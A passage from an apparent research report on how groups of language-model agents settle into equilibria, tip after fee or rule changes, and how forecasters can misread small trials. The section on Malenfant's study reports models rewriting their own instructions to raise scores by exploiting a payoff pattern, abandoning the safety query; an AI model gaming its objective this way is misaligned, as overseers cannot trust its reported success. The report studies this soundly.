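Temporarily cutting the fee to 0.3 has a large and lasting effect, unlike the cut to 0.4. After the fee returns to 0.6, the operator collects about 59 per period instead of 0.15.

The temporary cut has to last until adoption passes the middle equilibrium of 67%, or adoption will fall again when the fee returns to 0.6. If all the agents respond in each round to the share they last saw, this takes ten rounds at a fee of 0.3. Adoption rises from 0.25% to 5% in the first round, 27% by the eighth, 42% by the ninth and 77% by the tenth. An operator that restored the fee after eight rounds would see adoption fall back to almost nothing, and might wrongly conclude that the agents don't care about the fee.

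The global game instead predicts that agents switch at a fee of 0.5, whether the fee is rising or falling. An operator could tell the two theories apart by watching adoption at a fee of 0.4, or by raising the fee again after adoption has taken off.

The tipping fees depend on how strongly the agents respond to one another. They are about 0.20 and 0.80 with a coefficient of 20 instead of 10, and about 0.43 and 0.57 with a coefficient of 6. The cut to 0.4 would tip the agents if the coefficient were below about 6.9. Random errors could also tip them at 0.4, but with 100 agents this would usually take far too long to matter.

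### Testing the boundary on language models

De Marzo and colleagues tested this theory on groups of language-model agents. In their formula, an agent supports the first of two opinions with probability

½(1 + tanh[β(*M* + *h*)]),

where *M* is the share of agents that support the first opinion minus the share that support the second. Since ½(1 + tanh *x*) equals 1/(1 + exp(−2*x*)), and *M* equals 2*m* − 1, the formula can be rewritten as

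1 / (1 + exp(−4β(*m* − (1 − *h*)/2))).

Here 4β takes the place of the protocol's coefficient of 10, and (1 − *h*)/2 takes the place of its fee. A group has two stable states if β is above 1 and the bias *h*, ignoring its sign, is below

√(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β)) / β.

At β = 2.5 this limit is 0.362, which corresponds to the tipping fees of 0.319 and 0.681.

The nine models were small or mid-sized and dated from 2024 and 2025: Llama 3.1 8B, two sizes of Gemma 3, four Qwen models, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT-5 mini. The 100 pairs of opinions ranged from "capitalism" and "socialism" to "coffee" and "tea". De Marzo and colleagues estimated β and *h* for each model and pair, then checked which pairs fell inside the boundary. More than 60% of pairs fell inside it for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. Smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B conformed less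 and had fewer pairs inside the boundary.

They then checked whether groups of 50 agents behaved as predicted. For each model they picked 20 pairs at random and ran ten simulations of each, starting with 95% of the agents on the side the model was biased against. Groups inside the boundary mostly stayed on that side, and groups outside it mostly moved to the favoured opinion. The forecaster could have used individual agents' responses to predict whether a whole group would stay in place.

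De Marzo and colleagues also measured the tipping points by adding committed agents, which always stated the same opinion. They gradually changed how many there were and which side they supported, then reversed the sequence. When Gemma 3 27B agents chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", a group facing the same number of committed agents could hold either opinion, depending on which side had been stronger before. A group that had switched could also stay switched after the committed agents left.

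The predicted tipping points were close to the observed ones on average, but results for individual pairs of opinions varied, so the forecast is less reliable for any particular pair. The groups also had little time to settle between changes. If a step in this test means one agent's update, as it does elsewhere in the paper, each agent revised its opinion only about once before the next change.

The S-shaped curve appeared with all five prompts that De Marzo and colleagues tried, but its position and steepness changed somewhat. A new prompt could therefore remove one of a group's stable states. The curve also kept its shape in groups of 20 to 500. Larger groups conformed as strongly as smaller ones, or slightly more so, and had weaker biases, so they are at least as likely to get stuck.

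The agents had no payoffs and no memory, and each could see the opinions of all the others. Agents with memory might take longer to respond to a change, and agents that see only a few others might form separate clusters with different opinions. The tests also kept each model's bias fixed during a run and changed only the number of committed agents. A fee cut would change the bias, so applying the results to the protocol assumes the same curve would still hold.

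Two related papers support forecasting a group's behaviour from its members' responses. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) studied a coordination game and found that above a critical group size, simulations matched a calculation based on average behaviour. That calculation also shows which equilibrium each starting point leads to. The paper found different patterns in different models. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) replaced live models with response probabilities extracted from four of them, and these closely reproduced the live groups' behaviour.

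### How many committed agents does it take?

Agents with payoffs and a short memory can also get stuck in one equilibrium. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), randomly paired agents from a group of 24 each chose a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same name and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw its last five interactions, and the prompt didn't mention that it belonged to a group. Every group still settled on a single name, as did groups of up to 200 agents.

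When agents could choose only between the names Q and M, groups favoured M even though individual agents had no significant preference on their first move. Groups running Llama 3 70B or Llama 3.1 70B settled on M in all 40 runs, while those running Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 26. Flint Ashery and colleagues then started groups in full agreement on one name and made some agents always use the other. The table shows how many of these committed agents it took to convert the rest.

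| Model | Group size | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

In a comparable experiment with people, the critical share was between 21% and 25%. The Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents, so a forecast that they would keep it would have been wrong. A forecaster therefore needs to check that the current pattern is stable for the model in use, especially after a model update.

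Cutting the protocol's fee makes a later switch from the lower equilibrium to the upper one much easier, an effect that adoption figures would not show. By the same calculation, the operator would have to add 49 permanent adopters to the 100 agents to cause the switch at a fee of 0.6, but only 11 at a fee of 0.4.

The numbers in the table also depend on how long the experimenters waited. They ran three of the four models for at most 30 rounds, where each agent got about one turn per round. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated simple agents that follow the majority of their neighbours, with committed agents moving among them, in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*. In many of their settings, even a small committed minority eventually converted everyone, so a group that has not switched after 30 rounds may still switch later.

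### Do training data explain the conventions?

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg (2025) argued that the models might be reproducing descriptions of such experiments in their training data. When they gave a model the prompt, it identified the task as a coordination game, recommended repeating a successful choice and predicted rapid agreement. They also objected that agreement was trivial, because agents keep using a name that has just worked.

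In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that the models had described a game with one fixed partner. If every pair kept its first successful name, different pairs would keep different names, and the group would not agree. They added that a memorised rule of repeating whatever works could not explain why committed minorities succeed or why Llama 3.1 groups abandon Q.

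This reply is convincing about which name wins and when a group switches, since both depend on the model and on what the agents have seen. But the models may still have learned from their training data to copy a successful choice. For a forecaster, it matters more whether the behaviour would persist if the setting changed.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested this with newer experiments on open-weight models. When all the agents saw the names in the same order, they could agree just because they shared a preference among the names. When each agent saw the names in its own random order, seven of eight models still reached agreement but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, and the eighth no longer agreed reliably. Flint Ashery and colleagues had already randomised the order, so their results don't depend on agents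 seeing the names in the same order.

Memorisation seems to be a bigger problem in other games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that the second player earned 40 points by rejecting, and only one of twelve models moved its acceptance threshold to the right level. A response curve that describes behaviour well under the old payoffs may therefore be wrong under new ones.

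### When agents are paid to be in different places

In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) tested how groups respond to competing incentives. Twenty agents running Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly chose among 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15. Position 0 gave a bonus. The other positions gave a reward that was highest at position 12. Agents also earned 1 for choosing the same position as their neighbours.

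When the bonus was larger than the highest reward, all 20 agents chose position 0 in every measured round. When the reward was larger, most groups gathered at or near position 12. Under the same rules, with a bonus of 6 and a highest reward of 8.4, seven of eight groups ended near position 12 and one near position 0. Some groups also settled a few positions away from the best one. An agent that moved one position closer to the best one would have gained 0.7 but lost the 1 it earned for staying with the others.

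In an exploratory comparison, groups still ended near position 12 when the bonus was raised from 6 to 6.5, but all eight ended at position 0 when the highest reward was cut from 8.4 to 2.4. Qian suggests that interventions on such groups either switch them to another stable state or have no effect. However, the comparison is uneven because the cut to the reward was much larger than the increase in the bonus. Qian also ran new groups for each setting instead of changing the payoffs of an existing group. The results are evidence of abrupt responses and several equilibria, but they don't show whether a group that had already settled would have moved.

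### Why a sudden change can do more than a gradual one

So far, the tipping fees have not depended on how quickly the fee changes. Morris and Yildiz show that speed can matter when agents are unsure how their own payoffs compare with the others'. Their agents have the same payoffs as in the protocol, except that each has its own fee. An agent sees its fee change but doesn't know how much of the change is shared by everyone.

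One of their examples can be restated in terms of the protocol. Suppose agents expect a fee of 0.6, with individual differences of up to 0.05 either way. With 60% probability, nothing else has changed. Otherwise, a common change of any size has also occurred.

A fee of 0.57 is within the normal range, so an agent with that fee thinks it has probably just been lucky. It believes that any other agent has a 68% chance of facing a higher fee, and it can reasonably expect the others not to adopt. An agent with a fee of 0.4 knows there has been a common change. It can't tell whether its fee is higher or lower than the others', so it treats every share of adopters as equally likely, as the marginal agent does in a global game. Adopting is then the better choice because its fee is below 0.5.

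A sudden cut from 0.6 to 0.4 therefore makes everyone adopt. But if the fee falls by 0.01 at a time, and agents update the fee they expect after each step, few ever see anything unusual. Most can keep refusing at 0.4 and lower, until the expected fee is below 0.25. A larger sudden cut, from 0.8 to 0.55, would also leave agents' behavior unchanged, because not adopting is still the safer choice at 0.55.

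The same applies to fee increases. In a simulation by Morris and Yildiz, payoffs worsen by the equivalent of a fee increase from 0.5 to 0.65. Almost everyone continues to take part when this happens gradually, but almost everyone stops when it happens all at once. An operator that wants to raise its fee without losing adopters should therefore do so in small steps, while one that wants to attract adopters should make a single large cut.

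The result requires common changes to have fat tails, meaning that very large changes are rare but much more likely than under a normal distribution. Individual differences must have thinner tails. An agent that sees a very large change then attributes nearly all of it to a common cause. If both were normally distributed, the agent would attribute a fixed proportion of any change to individual differences. A larger change would make it more certain that its own fee was unusual, and large changes would no longer have a special effect.

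Morris and Yildiz argue that fat tails are plausible when a policy is new and nobody knows how much it will affect payoffs. Changes in prices, exchange rates and national output also have fat tails. But they caution against applying the model directly to whole economies, where differences between firms are usually so much larger than common changes that only an extremely large common change would stand out. AI agents that run the same software may have very similar costs, so a much smaller common change could stand out. The mechanism doesn't apply if the operator posts the exact fee and there are no other costs.

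The model also assumes some of the hysteresis it describes. It has agents keep doing what the majority did in the previous period whenever that is still a reasonable choice. Morris and Yildiz derive when that choice stops being reasonable.

### What a small trial can miss

Small trials of a policy can be badly misleading when several equilibria exist. Suppose the operator of the graded protocol cuts the fee from 0.6 to 0.3 for only some of the 100 agents. Adoption starts near zero, and each agent responds to the share of all 100 that adopt.

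| Agents offered a fee of 0.3 | Share of them that adopt |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5% |
| 50 | 7% |
| 80 | 10% |
| 100 | 99.9% |

Even in a trial with 80 agents, the lower fee appears to have little effect, because most of the benefit of adopting comes from other adopters. The lower equilibrium disappears only when the trial includes about 84 agents. Choosing the agents at random doesn't solve this, because the trial correctly measures the effect of cutting the fee for some agents, which is a different policy from cutting it for all of them.

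Trials that offer everyone a small cut have a similar weakness. Lowering the fee by 0.01 adds about 0.03 percentage points to adoption at a fee of 0.6, 0.3 points at 0.4 and 3 points at 0.33. The next cut, from 0.32 to 0.31, adds 90 points. The growing response is a useful warning only if the operator continues the trials until the fee is close to the tipping point. Trials at fees between 0.5 and 0.6 would give almost no sign that a tipping point exists.

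If agents reason as Morris and Yildiz describe, there may be no warning. An operator could lower the fee to 0.4 in small steps, see little adoption and conclude that 0.4 is too high. Another operator that cut its fee from 0.6 to 0.4 in one day could see everyone adopt. Data from the first system would give the wrong forecast for the second, even though the agents, the payoffs and the final fee are the same.

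## How do language-model agents respond to new prices and new models?

Past prices can affect what language-model agents do even in a game with only one equilibrium. So a forecaster who sees two systems behave differently at the same price can't conclude that the game has several equilibria. In *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), 50 agents repeatedly decided whether to join a shared project as its price changed.

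### Fifty agents and a changing price

Each agent had a private value for the project, θ, and these values ranged from 0 to 49 across the group. An agent that stayed out earned 0, and one that joined earned

θ + β*N* − *p*,

where *N* is the number of participants and *p* is the announced price. The number β measures how much each participant is worth to the others. Liu and colleagues set it to 0.25 in some sessions and 0.75 in others.

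The agents' actions are complements, as in the protocol example, but this game has only one equilibrium. Suppose the agents join in order of private value, highest first. Each new participant adds β to everyone's payoff, but the next agent's private value is 1 lower. Since β is below 1, each agent gains less from joining than the one before it, so joining stops being worthwhile at only one point.

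A β above 1 would have allowed several equilibria. With a β of 1.5 and a price of 60, for example, even the agent with a value of 0 would earn 15 if everyone joined, while the agent with a value of 49 would lose 9.5 if it joined alone. The experiment therefore tests how agents respond to prices, not how they select an equilibrium.

Each session used six prices, chosen so that equilibrium participation would be 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50. The prices rose steadily, fell steadily, or alternated between high and low, moving either towards the middle of the range or away from it. Their order doesn't affect equilibrium participation, which depends only on the current price. Before deciding, each agent forecast how many would join. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error of these forecasts, in participants, for agents running GPT-5.

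| Order of prices | β = 0.25, short memory | β = 0.25, full memory | β = 0.75, short memory | β = 0.75, full memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 6.2 | 2.2 | 11.1 | 5.2 |
| Falling | 9.0 | 2.5 | 17.2 | 5.0 |
| Jumping inwards | 15.9 | 6.5 | 18.7 | 13.9 |
| Jumping outwards | 17.2 | 4.3 | 18.7 | 9.1 |

Agents that saw a single price with no history had an error of 6.7 when β was 0.25 and 14.0 when it was 0.75.

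*When Machines Meet Each Other* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of network effects, has the same design, prices and error figures as the 2026 paper, so it isn't separate evidence, but it does help to interpret the numbers. The 2026 paper describes the errors as gaps in actual participation, while the 2025 paper defines them as errors in the agents' stated forecasts. The 2026 paper also describes the shortest memory as no history, but the order of prices could not have affected agents with no history. The 2025 paper's description, a memory of one round, fits the results better.

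The agents' main mistake was underestimating how much they would influence one another. A price rise of 1 directly causes one agent to leave. This makes the project less attractive to the others, so in equilibrium participation falls by 1.33 when β is 0.25 and by 4 when β is 0.75. Without any history, the agents' forecasts fell by only 1.1 and 1.6, respectively. They expected too many participants at high prices and too few at low ones.

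The order of past prices changed this response. When β was 0.75 and agents remembered every round, their forecasts fell by about 3.4 participants per unit of price if prices had moved steadily in one direction, but by only 1.2 if prices had jumped inwards. A forecaster who measured the response after steady price changes would have overestimated it almost threefold for a group that had the same payoffs and had seen the same prices, but with inward jumps.

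Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents were extending trends rather than reasoning about one another. The strongest support is that agents with full memory did no better than agents with no history on the inward jumps with a β of 0.75. The conclusion fits the other jumping sequences less well, because a longer memory reduced errors there too, from 17.2 to 4.3 in one case. Those agents may have learned from the record how participation varies with price, without needing a trend.

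The errors also depended on the model. With falling prices, full memory and a β of 0.25, the typical error was 9.2 for agents running Alibaba's Qwen3-Plus and 2.5 for those running GPT-5. Each session lasted only six rounds, so either model might have done better with more rounds.

If agents in the protocol example forecast this way, they would underestimate how many others will join after a fee cut. Adoption would then rise more slowly than in the equilibrium calculation. The shortfall is likely to be largest when agents depend heavily on one another, which is also when several equilibria are possible.

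### Trading in a double auction

In a double auction, buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade occurs when a bid meets an asking price. The economist Vernon Smith showed in 1962 that people trading this way soon approach the competitive price, at which buyers want as many units as sellers offer. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), Struski, Swistak and colleagues repeated one of his experiments with language models.

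Each market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers, who could each trade one unit per round. Their price limits ran from $0.75 to $3.25, and each agent knew only its own limit. The competitive equilibrium was six trades per round at $2.00. The table shows the fifth and last round, averaged over ten runs for each model, next to the results of Smith's human traders. Price dispersion is the standard deviation of prices around $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00.

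| Traders | Trades | Average price | Price dispersion | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |

Only the GPT-5.4 mini markets moved steadily towards the competitive price. Most agents improved on the best offer by one cent at a time, and GPT-5.4 agents usually waited until the gap between bids and asking prices had almost closed. Because each round ended after 300 turns, many profitable trades never took place. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that longer rounds might have produced more trades.

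The first offer was largely a matter of chance, but it also affected what followed. In markets of GPT-5.4 agents, whichever side posted second almost always opened at its own price limit, which left it no profit. Two groups with identical payoffs could therefore start at very different prices, depending on which side posted first.

In these markets, replacing GPT-5.4 mini with the larger GPT-5.4 would have cut the gains from trade by about a quarter without any change in the rules. Collusion is also harder to detect, because Gemini agents traded at 12% above the competitive price in the last round with no sign of an agreement. Regulators may treat such prices as a warning sign, but Struski and colleagues point out that this assumes agents would reach the competitive price if they were not colluding.

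### How the prompt changes competition

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found that changing the prompt can have as much effect as changing the payoffs. In one experiment, two Gemini Pro agents each chose how much to produce in a market where the price is 15 minus total output. If each agent maximises its own profit from a single round, each produces 5 and earns 25. If they evenly split the output that maximises their combined profit, each produces 3.75 and earns about 28.

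Agents whose prompt told them to consider only the current round settled at the one-round equilibrium. When the prompt instead covered many rounds and made clear that both agents could gain, they cooperated. Both started with an output of 5, one cut to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both were producing 3.75. The market price had risen from 5 to 7.5, although costs and demand had not changed.

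This cooperation isn't an equilibrium when the agents know which round is the last. Neither agent has a reason to limit its output in the last round, so limiting it in the round before can't secure later cooperation, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The agents still cooperated for several rounds before they began to raise their output near the end, to 4.5 in the ninth round and 5.25 in the tenth. A range of outcomes that includes only equilibria would have excluded most of their behaviour.

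The prompts gave the agents considerable help in cooperating. In a related game about sharing network capacity, Yao and colleagues told the agents to signal cooperation with low bids, match an opponent that did the same and punish one that didn't. When the prompt asked agents only to maximise total profit over many rounds, they changed their actions slowly, and the result depended on their random first choices. The experiments therefore show how much a prompt can change these agents' behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that the agents cooperate without being asked.

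The agents' behavior changed abruptly as payoffs became more unequal. They continued to cooperate when one firm gained slightly more from producing than the other, but switched to one-round best responses when the difference was large. A subsidy to one firm could therefore have little effect until it reached a certain size, and then end the cooperation.

In groups of more than two, agents cooperated when they could see what each of the others had done, but played erratically when they saw only the total. An agent needs only the total to calculate its own profit, so a standard model would predict the same behaviour in both cases. A market disclosure rule might therefore change these agents' behaviour even if it gives them no new information about their payoffs.

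### Copies of one model and mixtures of several

Copies of the same model are good at making the same choice when they have no history and cannot communicate. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, ran about 53,000 one-round games with 13 models. Each agent knew that the others were running the same model. The researchers varied the order of the options so that agents could not coordinate just by choosing the first one.

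Each pair's score ranges from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst equilibrium in which both players follow the same strategy. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of game, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four. Some much smaller models also did well in games where both players gain by making the same choice. Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B scored 0.7 to 0.9 in the Stag Hunt, where both players do best by hunting stag together but hunting hare is safer.

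The same models often failed when the best outcome required them to choose different actions. Three of Google's Gemma models scored below −0.5 in such games. Two copies that reason alike tend to pick the same action, and the game provides no basis for deciding which one should yield. Copies of one model might therefore all adopt the protocol, yet make poor decisions when acting as two airlines in a market with room for only one.

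Most models also scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player always does better by defecting, though both would be better off if neither did. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium and scores 0, so these models cooperated at least some of the time, which is another case of agents' behaviour falling outside the set of equilibria. An agent may reason that a copy of itself will make the same choice, so cooperating is better.

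Larger groups did worse. The researchers tested 11 smaller models in games between two teams of two or three agents. With three actions, nearly every model scored below 0 in nearly every type of game. The researchers left out Gemini and GPT because of the cost, so it isn't clear whether the strongest models could coordinate a group as large as the protocol's 100 agents.

Mixing models can remove the advantage agents get from reasoning alike. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) tested a Stag Hunt with agents from four model families. Without communication, they never hunted stag together. When each agent could send one word, they succeeded slightly more than half the time, and most of the cooperative messages were "stag". In a separate "coalition" setting, the same kind of message raised cooperation from 52% to 100%.

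A message of this kind doesn't change any payoffs, but it affects which equilibrium the agents play. A clear announcement might therefore help the protocol's operator more if users run a mix of models than if they all run the same one.

Updates from a single developer can also change how agents cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found differences in cooperation between generations of models as well as between companies.

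### Raising a cost when there are two equilibria

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, varied a cost in a game that has two equilibria at some values of that cost. Each of two agents must choose among several options, one of which is unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, by paying a query cost *k* and giving up a task of its own worth 0.35. It can then post a warning. An agent earns 0.15 for choosing correctly, and another 0.50 if the other agent does too.

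If both agents query, each earns 0.65 − *k*. If one stops, it still benefits from the other's warning and earns 0.50, so both querying is an equilibrium only when the cost *k* is below 0.15. Neither querying is an equilibrium at any cost, because one agent alone cannot achieve joint success, and each then earns 0.35 from its own task. Both agents earn more when both query than when neither does, as long as the cost is below 0.30, but between 0.15 and 0.30 each would earn more by letting the other query alone.

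The models responded very differently to the same cost:

- GPT-5.6 Sol queried 99% of the time at a cost of 0.15, 70% at 0.30 and 4% at 0.40.
- Claude Opus 4.8 queried every time when it was free, 46% of the time at 0.30 and 13% at 0.40.
- Claude Fable 5 queried 56% of the time when it was free, but only 6% at 0.15.

Two other models, Muse Spark 1.1 and Nemotron-3 Ultra, also queried less as the cost rose, but they often gave answers in an invalid format, so not all of the decline was a response to the cost.

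Sol and Opus kept querying when the cost rose well beyond 0.15 and stopped at around 0.30. For these two models, predicting that agents would do what was best for both of them would have been more accurate than predicting an equilibrium. Both predictions would have failed for Fable, which had almost stopped querying by the time the cost reached 0.15. Raising the cost from 0 to 0.15 would have nearly ended querying in a system running Fable but left it almost universal in one running Sol.

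In a simpler test, Malenfant fixed the partner's behaviour, told each agent its exact share of the team's reward, and varied that share along with the query cost. Sol, Opus and Nemotron changed their behaviour close to the point where querying began to increase their own payoff. Fable queried in 98% of the cases where doing so reduced its own payoff, although it correctly identified which choice would give it more. In its written reasons, Fable sometimes acknowledged the loss but gave priority to protecting the other agent. A forecaster who had measured Fable's response in this test would have expected the query cost to make little difference in the full game, but it made a large one.

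Malenfant also let models rewrite their own instructions to raise their scores. Muse's team success rate rose from 22% to 100%, while its querying rate fell from 51% to almost zero. The option with the highest visible payoff had always been the unsafe one, and the new instructions relied on this pattern. When Malenfant removed the pattern, success fell to 12.5%, and when he made the option with the lowest visible payoff unsafe instead, success fell to zero. Lucas's objection applies here too, since the rule that worked under the old conditions failed under the new ones, and its failure could not have been predicted from its earlier success rate.

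### Electricity bids after a tariff change

*Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) simulated ten households with spare solar power and ten that wanted to buy it. Buyers could always buy from the utility at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, and sellers could always sell to it at 10 cents, so any price in between was better for both. In each of 100 rounds, agents running GPT-5 mini submitted bids and asking prices. All successful traders paid or received the same price, halfway between the lowest accepted bid and the highest accepted asking price.

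The price rose from about 14 cents to 18 and was still rising at the end. Lotfi and colleagues compare it with an equilibrium price of 15 cents and conclude that sellers were exploiting buyers. But their auction has many equilibria. If all buyers bid 18 cents and all sellers ask for 18, a buyer that bids less pays the utility 20, and a seller that asks for more gets only 10. Every other price between 10 and 20 cents is an equilibrium for the same reason. The price may therefore have been moving slowly from one equilibrium towards others that favoured sellers.

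They then raised both of the utility's prices by 7 cents and tested a mixed population. A third of the agents ran the language model, a third bid at random, and a third used a simple learning rule that usually repeats the price with the best average reward. The language-model agents completed about as many trades as before and earned about as much. The learning agents did worse than the random bidders, because they kept choosing prices that had worked under the old tariffs.

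The comparison was uneven because the language-model agents' prompt included the new tariffs and the random bidders chose from the new price range, but the learning agents had only their old averages. Still, the result shows that a language model can use an announced price change without trial and error.

Stable average earnings don't show which price the agents reached. After the change, every price from 17 to 27 cents was an equilibrium, and buyer and seller together gain 10 cents per kilowatt-hour at any of them. A system that had been trading at 18 cents could have stayed there or moved up to 25 along with the tariffs. A forecaster could have been confident that trade would continue, but not about how buyers and sellers would divide the gains.

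### A new model that nobody uses

Releasing a new model gives everyone who delegates decisions to AI another option. Canen and Song's method of forecasting from past data doesn't cover new options. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) estimates the effects of such releases from games between the models.

The data come from GLEE, a collection of about 80,000 games of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion between 13 models, covering 1,320 configurations of rules and stakes. The average results for each pair of models serve as payoffs in a second game, in which two people, Alice and Bob, each choose a model to act for them. A regulator chooses the rules, such as whether the agents can exchange messages or what each knows about the other, to make the outcome as fair or as efficient as possible.

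In one bargaining example, four models are available and the regulator wants an even split. The best rule keeps each side's patience private. Alice then gains access to a fifth model, Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Situation | Alice's model | Bob's model | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| After it, under the old rule | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.976 |
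| After it, under the new rule | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.990 |

If the regulator kept the old rule, Alice would gain by using the new model and Bob would lose. The regulator therefore switches to a rule under which each side knows how patient the other is. Nobody uses the new model under this rule, yet Alice is better off than before the model's release and Bob is worse off. Shapira and colleagues call this a "Poisoned Apple". An option that nobody chose also changed the outcome in the lending example from Basteck and colleagues, but it did so by changing the lenders' expectations of one another, not a regulator's choice of rule.

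Shapira and colleagues repeated the calculation for every possible set of two or more models and every model that could be added to it. This gave 53,079 releases for each type of game and each of the regulator's goals. The regulator's old rule was no longer the best after 43% to 53% of the releases, depending on the game and the goal. Many releases helped one side and hurt the other, and in up to about 30% of these cases, nobody used the new model.

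These percentages count every change in the best rule, however small the benefit of switching. In the bargaining example, fairness would have been only 0.014 lower under the old rule than under the new one. The data average about 17 games for each pair of models under each set of rules, so chance could account for some of the smaller differences. The 13 models are also old, and their releases are hypothetical because the calculation adds the models in every possible order. The results are good evidence that a release can change the best rule, but a much rougher guide to how often a regulator would need to act.

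The effect became more common when the regulator could also ban one model. The share of opposing payoff changes that involved an unused new model rose from 25.0% to 40.6% in bargaining with fairness as the goal, and from 18.3% to 35.7% in persuasion with efficiency as the goal. The regulator's best response to a release may be to both change the rules and ban a model other than the new one, so a release can lead to a very different combination of rules and bans. When the regulator could ban many models, the effect became less common again.

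The regulator can always choose to ban nothing, so having the power to ban never makes the outcome worse by its own measure. But this power makes the effect of a release on Alice and Bob harder to predict, because a forecaster must work out both the rule and the ban that the regulator will choose.

### What averaging over equilibria hides

The game of choosing a model can have several equilibria. Shapira and colleagues calculate fairness, efficiency and payoffs at each equilibrium their software returns, then take a simple average. This avoids choosing whichever equilibrium suits the regulator, but it still assumes that each returned equilibrium is equally likely to be selected.

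In the protocol example, averaging across equilibria can give the wrong prediction. With two agents and a fee of 0.6, the equilibria are that neither adopts, that both adopt, and that each adopts with a probability of 60%. Average adoption across the three is 53%. At a fee of 0.4, the probability in the third equilibrium falls to 40% and the average falls to 47%. Averaging therefore predicts that cutting the fee reduces adoption, because it gives the third equilibrium the same weight as the other two, even though that equilibrium is unstable and its adoption rate falls when the fee does.

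A regulator could instead judge each rule by its worst equilibrium. Suppose rule X has two equilibria, with fairness of 1.0 and 0.8, and rule Y has one, with fairness of 0.88. X has the higher average (0.90), but the regulator would choose Y because its worst equilibrium is fairer than X's.

A new model can also affect a regulator that uses average fairness differently from one that uses the worst case. If the model adds another equilibrium with fairness of 0.8 under rule X, the average under X falls to 0.87 and the regulator that uses the average switches to rule Y. The regulator that uses the worst case has already chosen Y. If the model instead adds an equilibrium with fairness of 0.7 under Y, only the regulator that uses the worst case switches. The figure of 43% to 53% could therefore be higher or lower under worst-case reporting.

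Claims about who gains and who loses would become more cautious. When payoffs are averaged across equilibria, Alice gains from a release if her average payoff rises. She gains whichever equilibrium is played only if her lowest payoff after the release is above her highest payoff before it. If the regulator's choices stayed the same, no more releases would pass this test than the averaging test, because any release that passed it would also raise her average.

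One part of the result, the classification of new models as unused, holds without an assumption about which equilibrium occurs. Shapira and colleagues count a new model as unused only if its average probability of being chosen is zero. Since probabilities can't be negative, a zero average means the model is unused in every equilibrium under the new rule.

Judging outcomes by the worst case instead of the average would also make some bans look more useful. If a ban on one model removed the equilibrium with fairness of 0.8 under rule X, the average would rise from 0.90 to 1.0, but the worst case would rise from 0.80 to 1.0. A regulator that worries about the worst case therefore has more reason to ban a model that makes a bad equilibrium possible, even if people rarely use that model. Shapira and colleagues could work out how often bans would have this effect without running new games, because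 their software already returns the equilibria at which the worst cases occur.

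## What did automated bidders do when auction rules changed?

Online advertising offers a longer record of agents' behaviour than the experiments with language models, and it comes from real markets. When someone opens a web page, an exchange auctions each advertising space within milliseconds, and software bids on the advertisers' behalf. In the late 2010s, many exchanges and publishers changed the rule that sets the price.

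Under the old rule, the second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so its best strategy is to bid its full value. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. Bidding full value would leave no profit, so bidders do better to bid less, which economists call bid shading. The best amount to shade depends on what the others bid.

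Under standard assumptions, first-price and second-price auctions bring in the same average revenue in equilibrium. In the earlier two-bidder auction, that average is one third. If both bidders kept bidding their full values after a switch to first-price, instead of lowering their bids to half their values, average revenue would double to two thirds. With five such bidders, it would rise by 25%. A forecast that revenue won't change could therefore be badly wrong in the first week even if it is right in the long run.

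### One multiplier for every bid

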